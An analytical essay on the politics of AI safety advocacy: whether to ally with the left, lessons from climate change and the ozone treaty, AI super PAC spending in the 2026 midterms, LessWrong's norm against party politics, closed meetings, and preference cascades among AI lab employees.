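### An alliance with the left

Some advocates think AI safety should stop trying to be bipartisan and join the left. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that the left has wanted to restrict AI for years, while the right has nothing comparable to offer. The commenter also blamed some of the movement's mistakes on its aversion to the left, arguing that many safety-minded people lacked the left's distrust of commercial motives and so joined AI companies, which then raced one another and went to work for the US government.

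The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, so an alliance would tie the movement to people who reject its central belief, that AI may transform the world. The commenter cited two left-wing writers in response who have described AI destroying life on Earth. Another participant thought both writers were mainly complaining about culture and had mentioned the end of the world only in passing.

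Bannon and Sanders both want limits on AI but agree on very little else. Allies can have different reasons for supporting a law, but they need to want the same parts of it. Someone who thinks AI barely works may want rules on bias, privacy and electricity use, and would have little reason to defend a clause about losing control of AI if the industry offered to accept the rest of the law.

Before Democrats won Congress, the author also said that Republicans would stay in power until at least 2028 and that several of them, including Hawley, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis, had expressed worries about AI. An alliance with the left is now more useful because Democrats will decide which AI bills get a hearing, but they still can't enact one without Trump's support or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

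### What happened to climate change

The essay uses climate change to argue that describing an issue in universal terms can't keep it neutral. Campaigners talked about polar bears and the future of everyone's children, but Americans divided by party anyway. The essay gives three reasons. Remedies such as carbon taxes threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the issue as left-wing. The remedies also resembled what the left already wanted, including regulation and international cooperation. And climate activists commented on every other cause, which convinced skeptical Republicans that climate action came bundled with those causes.

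The essay offers no evidence for how much each of these mattered. The ozone layer is a useful comparison. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying this layer of gas, which protects people from ultraviolet light. This danger was also invisible and global, and campaigners described it in similarly universal terms. In 1987, Ronald Reagan's administration signed a treaty to limit the chemicals, and the Senate approved it with no votes against.

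Only a small number of companies made those chemicals, and the largest American producer, DuPont, came to support phasing them out and could sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from most cars, power stations and factories, so limiting it threatens far more businesses and jobs. The two campaigns differed much more in their remedies and opponents than in their wording. (The evidence for the ozone hole was also easier to show to the public.)

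Dislike of the remedies may have affected what people believed about the science. Psychologists call it "solution aversion" when people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. A Republican who opposes regulation has a motive to question a danger that seems to require a lot of it. If AI safety comes to mean a large federal agency, some people may start to doubt the danger for the same reason.

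But the remedies don't explain why Republican leaders changed their minds. In 2008 John McCain, the party's presidential candidate, campaigned on a plan to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The following year, a Democratic president asked for much the same remedy, and the House passed a bill based on it with only eight Republican votes.

Voters divided over a longer period, according to the Gallup polls on climate worry. Newspapers also gave readers more party cues over these years by featuring politicians more and scientists less in their climate coverage. Al Gore, one of the best-known campaigners, was a former Democratic vice president and could not have come across as neutral whatever words he chose.

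No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Industries that opposed carbon limits also gave money to politicians, so the influence of organized opposition overlapped with that of party leaders. Remedies, opponents and party leaders each plausibly contributed to the result, while advocates' wording seems to have mattered less.

There is hardly any evidence on how activists' other causes affect the way people see them. One commenter wonders what Greta Thunberg now believes about climate change, because she once presented it as something close to an existential threat but seems to the commenter to have dropped the subject. The same commenter doesn't doubt that Richard Stallman, a campaigner for free software, cares about the climate, because he posts about it almost every day, even though he also writes about everything from foreign politics to terminology. Perhaps people mind an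 activist's other opinions less when the activist keeps talking about the main cause.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The AI industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic has put millions of dollars behind groups that want stricter rules for companies like itself, and it is hard to think of an oil company that did anything comparable. Politicians who want to regulate AI can therefore find allies and money inside the industry, but their opponents can describe any rule Anthropic supports as regulatory capture.

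AI also doesn't fit the parties' existing positions as neatly as climate does. The essay on second causes notes that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. Climate campaigners had fewer arguments that appealed specifically to the right. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) found that worry about AI wasn't tied to one party and that some of Trump's prominent allies opposed his AI policy. This could change, as it did with climate, on which the parties were much closer in 2000 than they are now.

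The cost of AI safety measures depends on which ones advocates choose. Safety tests for frontier models would fall on a handful of companies, as the ozone treaty did. A long pause in AI development would be more like a carbon limit, because many investors and businesses now depend on AI. That is one reason garrison expects it to be extremely hard to persuade Trump to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market.

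Climate change did not divide every country along the same lines. For example, a British commenter said that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, are split roughly in half over climate action. The commenter suspected that AI safety will divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. In the United States, that would put supporters of an international treaty on one side and people who want to beat China on the other, and some members of both parties would have to switch sides.

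### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterm campaign. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The table uses figures NDTV Profit published in the week of the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
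| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. The spending totals are also rough. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total.

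Both networks had a separate arm for each party, and neither presented itself as Democratic or Republican. Public First's leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. This resembles the essay's advice to recruit champions on both sides.

#### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and many had little record on AI, so the difference doesn't show that voters preferred candidates who favored light regulation or that Leading the Future spent its money better.

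A group's win rate mostly shows how cautiously it chose its races. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Leading the Future's.

Both networks mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Because candidates in a primary compete for the same party's nomination, these races can show whether AI money matters, but not whether the issue divides Democrats from Republicans.

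Winning candidates also don't always agree with the groups that backed them. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Such spending may buy access to politicians, which could help the group weaken a bill later, but the candidates' victories don't show support for its policy.

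#### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Weigel reported in November 2025 that the attention had helped Bores, who was then far from the favorite, but he finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores's defeat is a poor warning to politicians who want to regulate AI, though many people took it as one. Stan notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the subject could choose either candidate. Money alone doesn't explain the result either, because Bores's supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. We can't tell from a single race whether he would have lost by more without that support or won without the attacks.

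The victory may have hurt Leading the Future. According to NDTV Profit, the victory mobilized AI safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of the group's super PAC, said in October that he wouldn't donate again.

#### A swing that affected almost everyone

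Late in the campaign, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

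It might show that, but Republicans with the opposite position also lost. In Texas, Abbott and the Republican candidate for Senate, Ken Paxton, had both turned against data centers before the election. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If Republicans lost whether Anthropic's allies or Andreessen's paid for their advertisements, something other than AI policy was probably responsible. The outside money also arrived in South Carolina because Graham was already in trouble, so a loss by a candidate who received it is not surprising.

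Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of voters in the exit polls blamed Trump for high prices. CBS News called the election a referendum on him, and most voters thought he was wrong to take military action against Iran.

To estimate the effect of candidates' positions on AI, a researcher would have to compare Republicans in similar districts who took different positions. If those who opposed data centers did 12 points worse than in the previous election and the others did 14 points worse, the 2-point difference would be a first estimate. That estimate could mislead, because candidates who are already losing have more reason to switch to the popular side, as Abbott and Paxton may have done.

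#### What voters said about AI

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Asked about data centers, 23% called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The television networks and the Associated Press shared exit polls conducted by the firm SSRS, so similar figures from NBC and CBS aren't independent evidence.

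In the exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers crucial or major, but nearly 90% said the same about the cost of living. When a Gallup poll cited by the Cato Institute asked voters to rank issues, AI and data centers came 10th out of 11, ahead of only climate change. The exit poll also asked about data centers, not about safety tests or extinction, so a voter angry about her electricity bill could have called data centers crucial without having heard of either.

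The best evidence that the issue helped Democrats is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Of those who opposed data centers in their community, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, so Democrats' dislike of data centers does not fully explain the result.

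But the survey can't rule out that people who already preferred a Democratic candidate adopted that candidate's opinion of data centers. It also measured intentions three months before the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

The midterms show that a party can campaign against the AI industry and win by a large margin, but garrison's argument also requires that it won for that reason, which the results don't establish. The reaction in Congress may be a better test. Representative Greg Casar wants the new Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. If Republicans respond by defending the companies, the parties could divide quickly, even though many of their voters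 agree. Hawley's support for a moratorium suggests that not all Republicans will defend the companies.

### The premise with the least support

A federal law almost certainly needs support from both parties because of the number of votes required in the Senate. The evidence is mixed on whether one party resists policies associated with the other, and the answer probably depends on the proposal. The weakest premise is that advocates' own conduct affects whether AI safety becomes partisan, at least when that conduct is voicing opinions on unrelated subjects.

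There is some evidence that opponents use such opinions. The memo about effective altruists and shrimp welfare used the kind of material the essay warns against giving them, although the wider campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the public. The choices advocates make about AI policy itself probably matter more, such as when Idaho's legislators dropped the bias requirement from their bill on pretrial software.

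An advocate who stops posting about zoning loses very little, so the essay's advice may be worth following even if its benefit is uncertain. Turning down partisan allies could do much more harm. From January, Democrats will run every congressional committee that could hold a hearing on AI, so a group that refused to work with them for fear of looking partisan would lose its best chance of getting one. The group could accept Republican invitations just as readily, but after the midterms there will be fewer Republicans in Congress to send them.

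## Restricting discussion to trusted groups

An advocate who doesn't post her views on immigration online can still discuss them with colleagues over dinner. People in AI safety have long avoided some subjects in public and limited who can join their private discussions, because they fear how outsiders would react.

| Practice | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forum norm against party politics | The subject, though anyone can read | LessWrong, where many people first discussed AI risk |
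| Private draft | The readers, until publication | A strategy paper that its author shows to a dozen colleagues |
| Invitation-only meeting with a non-attribution rule | Who attends and what they may repeat | A 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico |
| Closed briefing for lawmakers | Press and public | A US Senate forum on AI in September 2023 |
| Employer's limit on staff speech | What employees may say anywhere | OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 |

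The best-known non-attribution rule comes from Chatham House, a London policy institute. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there.

A laboratory that knows how to make a virus deadlier has reason to hide the method even from people who share its politics, because the information is dangerous whoever reads it. A memo about whether to seek Republican allies, by contrast, is dangerous only if someone misreads it or quotes it to embarrass the author. The case for hiding the memo therefore depends on predicting how readers will respond, and speakers often get this wrong.

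### The norm on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) advises people who write about reasoning not to take their examples from current politics. Once people know which side they are on, they treat arguments as soldiers, and criticizing a bad argument for their own side feels like treason. Yudkowsky objects to a standard AI problem in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Students meant to learn how to reason from conflicting rules may start thinking about Nixon instead, and a Republican student may feel unwelcome. If a point is inherently political, he suggests using Louis XVI as the example.

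The essay calls politics an important domain for individuals to think about rationally, and it doesn't tell anyone to stay out of it. But on LessWrong the essay came to stand for a broader norm against discussing party politics at all. A later critic of the norm suggested that this might have happened because some readers learned that politics makes people irrational, doubted that they were exceptions, and decided to avoid thinking about it.

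By 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime member, wanted to relax the norm. In *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*, he objects to the habit of discussing political disputes only in general terms, which he says encourages hidden agendas. To take an invented example, suppose a member thinks AI safety groups should refuse money from a certain Democratic donor. Under the norm, the member writes instead about whether charities should accept controversial gifts. Readers then argue about museums and tobacco companies, and nobody can point out that the member's principle doesn't fit the donor he has in mind.

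Dai's real example is a 2009 argument about whether some comments on the site were offensive. Three other members had proposed general ways of understanding the problem before he offered his own. He doubts they could have made progress if most of them hadn't known which comments were in dispute.

Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, replied that he wanted to discuss AI safety on LessWrong without readers associating him with political opinions he might not hold. He preferred to discuss politics in person. He said that moving all AI safety research offline would slow it considerably, but that little would be lost by moving political discussion offline, because online it was so rarely a search for truth. He admitted that discussing politics in person was harder for people who lived far from places like the San Francisco Bay Area.

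Dai answered that reducing the risk of catastrophe is inherently political, so a growing movement would conflict with other people's politics whether or not its members had practiced. Another participant doubted that anyone could separate political subjects from other subjects. Astronomy, which was not political in Berkeley in 2019, was political in Rome in 1632, when Galileo was in trouble for defending the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun.

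Dai was right about the collision, as the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism shows. It is less clear that arguing on a forum would have prepared anyone for it. One commenter proposed learning politics by working for a party or a campaign. Dai thought people needed both practical experience and forum discussion, but complained that in political settings he couldn't find anyone to discuss politics with who knew basic probability and game theory. A group that discusses politics only with people who know those subjects will miss much of what campaign workers could teach it.

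### *The Bell Curve*

The most heated dispute about the norm was over a review of a book unrelated to AI. *The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, argues that intelligence strongly affects how Americans fare in life, and discusses differences in average test scores between racial groups. Many scientists have rejected its treatment of race. A LessWrong member posted *[Book Review] “The Bell Curve” by Charles Murray* (2021), which accepts many of the book's claims but criticizes other parts, such as its use of students in Japan and Hong Kong in a book about Americans. Members then argued over whether the site should host the review beside work on AI safety.

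One participant wanted to ban posts about the book, saying that this post could provoke more backlash than any other he remembered on LessWrong. He estimated that a ban would affect fewer than five posts a year. He cared because the site could lead people into AI safety research, as it had led him to the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work.

An opponent argued that this route depended on open discussion, because people frustrated by taboos elsewhere came to the site to talk freely, learned about AI risk there, and sometimes made a career of it. Both sides were relying on anecdotes. The advocate of a ban said he had stayed for the quality of the reasoning, while another member had joined because of the openness. The opponent suggested finding out by asking former members what had driven them away.

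A critic of the proposed ban said that leaving out relevant facts can mislead readers without any lying. An advocate of silence replied that openly avoiding a whole subject is different, because it gives readers no picture rather than a distorted one. Both could be right, depending on how much a site leaves out. If six of ten studies on a question point one way and four the other, a site that removes the three most offensive of the six leaves three against four, so the evidence seems to favor the opposite conclusion. A site that excludes the whole subject gives readers no impression of the answer. The advocate's argument therefore supports an openly announced ban on a subject but not the removal of individual posts.

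The critic also objected that a ban would let people who take offense decide what everyone else may discuss. He compared such a ban to paying a hacker's ransom, which may be prudent but does not serve the public. The advocate of silence thought that outrage was mostly a reflex, so giving in to it would not encourage people to demand more.

All these arguments depend on predicting distant effects, and *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* argues that most people vastly overestimate how well they can do that. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can voice publicly without seeming extreme.) Critics of effective altruism later had enough to attack in its best-known causes, such as shrimp welfare, that banning five posts a year might have changed very little. Giving technical work its own site was an easier precaution. The Alignment Forum has a separate address partly for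 researchers who would rather not appear on LessWrong.

### Closed meetings and MIRI's change of policy

The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 under the Chatham House Rule and without journalists. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people worried about superintelligence, at a time when many of the researchers thought the worry was silly. Skeptics could ask sympathetic questions there without the press reporting them. The public could still judge the open letter the participants produced, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial.

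Closed meetings about public decisions attract more suspicion. In September 2023 senators met Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and others behind closed doors to discuss AI legislation. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the secrecy. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit that November, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts signed an open letter calling it a closed-door event that had excluded the people most affected by AI.

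A public hearing doesn't necessarily make lawmakers perform for the cameras. At the Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026, most senators asked good questions and understood terms such as "misalignment", according to an enthusiastic observer Mowshowitz quotes. But hardly anyone else seems to have watched the hearing.

Outsiders also can't check who gets invited to a closed meeting. Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, considered how well a summit's guest list represented the different factions in AI safety. He named people who might speak for each faction, such as Holly Elmore for those who want a pause. He guessed the summit deserved a medium score, "not great, not terrible", but he didn't know exactly who had been invited.

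The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried both secrecy and publicity. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, mainly because the results might help people build dangerous AI sooner, rather than because they might be misread. In 2021 it published long conversations about the difficulty of alignment, including some between Yudkowsky and Ngo, that were held in private chat channels. This let the participants think aloud first and outsiders examine the argument later. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made persuading the public and policymakers its priority, which meant it could not keep much of its reasoning private.

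Private messages may not stay private either. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize AI risk, apologized for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. People often write more carelessly for a trusted group than for the public, so a leak can do more damage than an open statement would have.

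### Whether privacy improves judgment

Much of the best evidence on restricting discussion comes from outside AI. For years, members of the committee that sets American interest rates believed that nobody kept transcripts of their meetings. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the discussions before and after this change. Afterward, newer members came better prepared, citing more figures and covering a wider range of topics, but they also took less part in policy debate and sounded more like the chairman. The researchers thought the benefits of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

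Publicity did the kind of harm that defenders of private meetings describe, but it also made people prepare more thoroughly. The comparison with AI safety is loose, because the committee makes binding decisions and its members are experts with staff.

A closed group also tends to consist of people who already agree. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Each group contained only people from liberal Boulder or only people from conservative Colorado Springs. Anonymous answers afterwards showed that the liberals had become more liberal, the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups more alike. The cause was the choice of participants rather than the privacy, so a private group could avoid some of this by including people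 who disagree with it.

Closed discussion doesn't always reduce public trust. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht et al., 2014) asked people to judge invented accounts of how officials had made decisions about schools. Officials who met privately and then carefully explained their reasons were usually judged about as favorably as those who met in public. Meeting in public helped only when the officials debated in an exemplary way. An AI safety group that meets privately could therefore publish the arguments it considered as well as its conclusion. However, people who already suspect the group of a plot will probably be less accepting than people judging school officials.

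### "Structurally power-seeking"

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who worry about AI, and keeping research or models private. He thinks the community is more power-seeking in this sense than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel that time is short and concentrate on elites.

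Ngo argues that outsiders can't see motives, so they watch who is gaining power and resist them. His examples include criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial journalism and the rise of the accelerationists. If he is right, private meetings invite resistance even when everyone attending is honest, because a selfish group would also meet privately and give the same assurances. He recommends informing the public, creating ways to keep power from becoming concentrated, and giving up the idea that it is the community's job to "ensure" that AI goes well.

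Several readers pointed out that OpenAI, where Ngo worked when he wrote this, was seeking far more power than any safety group and might benefit if such groups had less influence. Ngo agreed that AI companies seek power but thought everyone already knew it. His job at OpenAI is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Another reader asked Ngo how he knew that AI safety was more power-seeking than groups like the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo agreed that these were good examples and said he had claimed only that AI safety was more power-seeking than most advocacy groups. Neither had measured anything, and Ngo's claim would be hard to establish.

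Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs LessWrong, denied that the community was a single power base. His reasons were that a major funder had stopped supporting groups like his and that he wanted parts of the movement to have less influence. Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian who denies sharing a power base with the Baptists, while admitting that they mix socially and often campaign for the same policies. Members of the two churches see large differences between them, but a stranger sees two kinds of Christian. Habryka describes the groups' behavior more accurately, but Ngo is probably right about how they look to outsiders.

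Ngo also considers most proposals for AI safety regulation structurally power-seeking, because they would let AI safety people decide which models to allow. Whether they would depends on who tests the models, and a law could assign the testing to an agency that employs few AI safety people. In a separate exchange about MIRI's plans, another commenter argued that people who ask the US government to stop dangerous AI gain hardly any power themselves.

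A later reviewer of the post accepted its factual claims but thought it had little practical value. The reviewer thought American politics is so divided that AI safety was bound to become polarized once voters cared about it, unless the electoral system changed. If the reviewer is right, more openness would not have kept the subject out of party politics, though it might still have made the community look less suspicious.

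### Preference falsification and thresholds

When people restrict what they say, others can misjudge how many agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misstate their views in public because they expect to suffer for being honest. In work that led to his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people privately opposed their communist governments but didn't know how many others did. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

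In a simple version of the theory, a person speaks when the value she places on being honest at least equals the penalty for speaking, which shrinks as more people speak. If honesty is worth 7 to her, and the penalty is 10 minus the number of people who have already spoken, she will speak once three others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had called this required number of others a person's threshold in a 1978 paper on collective behavior.

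If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first speaks without waiting for anyone, the second speaks because one person has, the third because two have, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6 and private opinions might be exactly the same, yet an outsider would see unanimity in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second.

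An equally small event can break the silence. Suppose the most cautious person, with a threshold of 9, quits her job and has nothing left to fear, so her threshold drops to 0. Now two people speak, which is enough for the two whose threshold is 2 to join them. That makes four, and the others soon follow.

The effect of closed meetings on public discussion may depend on why people stay quiet. If they are waiting for others to take a public risk, learning in private that everyone agrees won't make anyone speak. But if they mainly fear being alone in their opinion, a frank private meeting could make everyone there more willing to speak publicly.

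### Laboratory employees in autumn 2026

Mowshowitz describes what happened after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic as a "preference cascade". Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He said he had enjoyed the job and loved the people but thought AI was already progressing too fast. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published interviews with current and former AI lab employees about AI's danger to humanity. Most were former employees, which Mowshowitz attributes to pressure on current staff to keep quiet.

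The threshold model predicts this, since people who have left have less to lose. There is also older evidence that employees were holding back. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for protection for staff who raise concerns about AI. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

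However, people at AI companies could speak openly about their fear of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives his own estimate of the risk publicly. If employees were hiding an opinion, it was more likely to be that their own company was acting recklessly, which is much riskier to say at work.

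They may also have changed their minds. They had learned of the attack on Hugging Face during the summer, and a researcher who trusted her company's safeguards in June could reasonably have stopped trusting them by September. O'Callahan's statement fits either explanation, because he didn't say when he had come to think that AI was moving too fast. Alternatively, about as many employees may have spoken as before, but to a much larger audience.

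Repeated anonymous surveys of laboratory staff could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Worry in anonymous surveys | Number of employees speaking publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | Steady | Rises |
| Changed minds | Rises | Rises |
| More public attention | Steady | Steady |

More than one explanation could be true, and in a real cascade people who hear colleagues speak may come to agree with them. A survey could also ask employees how many of their colleagues they think are worried. If most employees were worried but thought few others were, the case for preference falsification would be much stronger.

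No such series of surveys seems to exist, and the few people named are a small fraction of the many thousands these companies employ. Interviewing employees now about what they used to think is a poor substitute, because if worry about AI has become respectable, someone who changed her mind in August has a reason to say she was worried all along.
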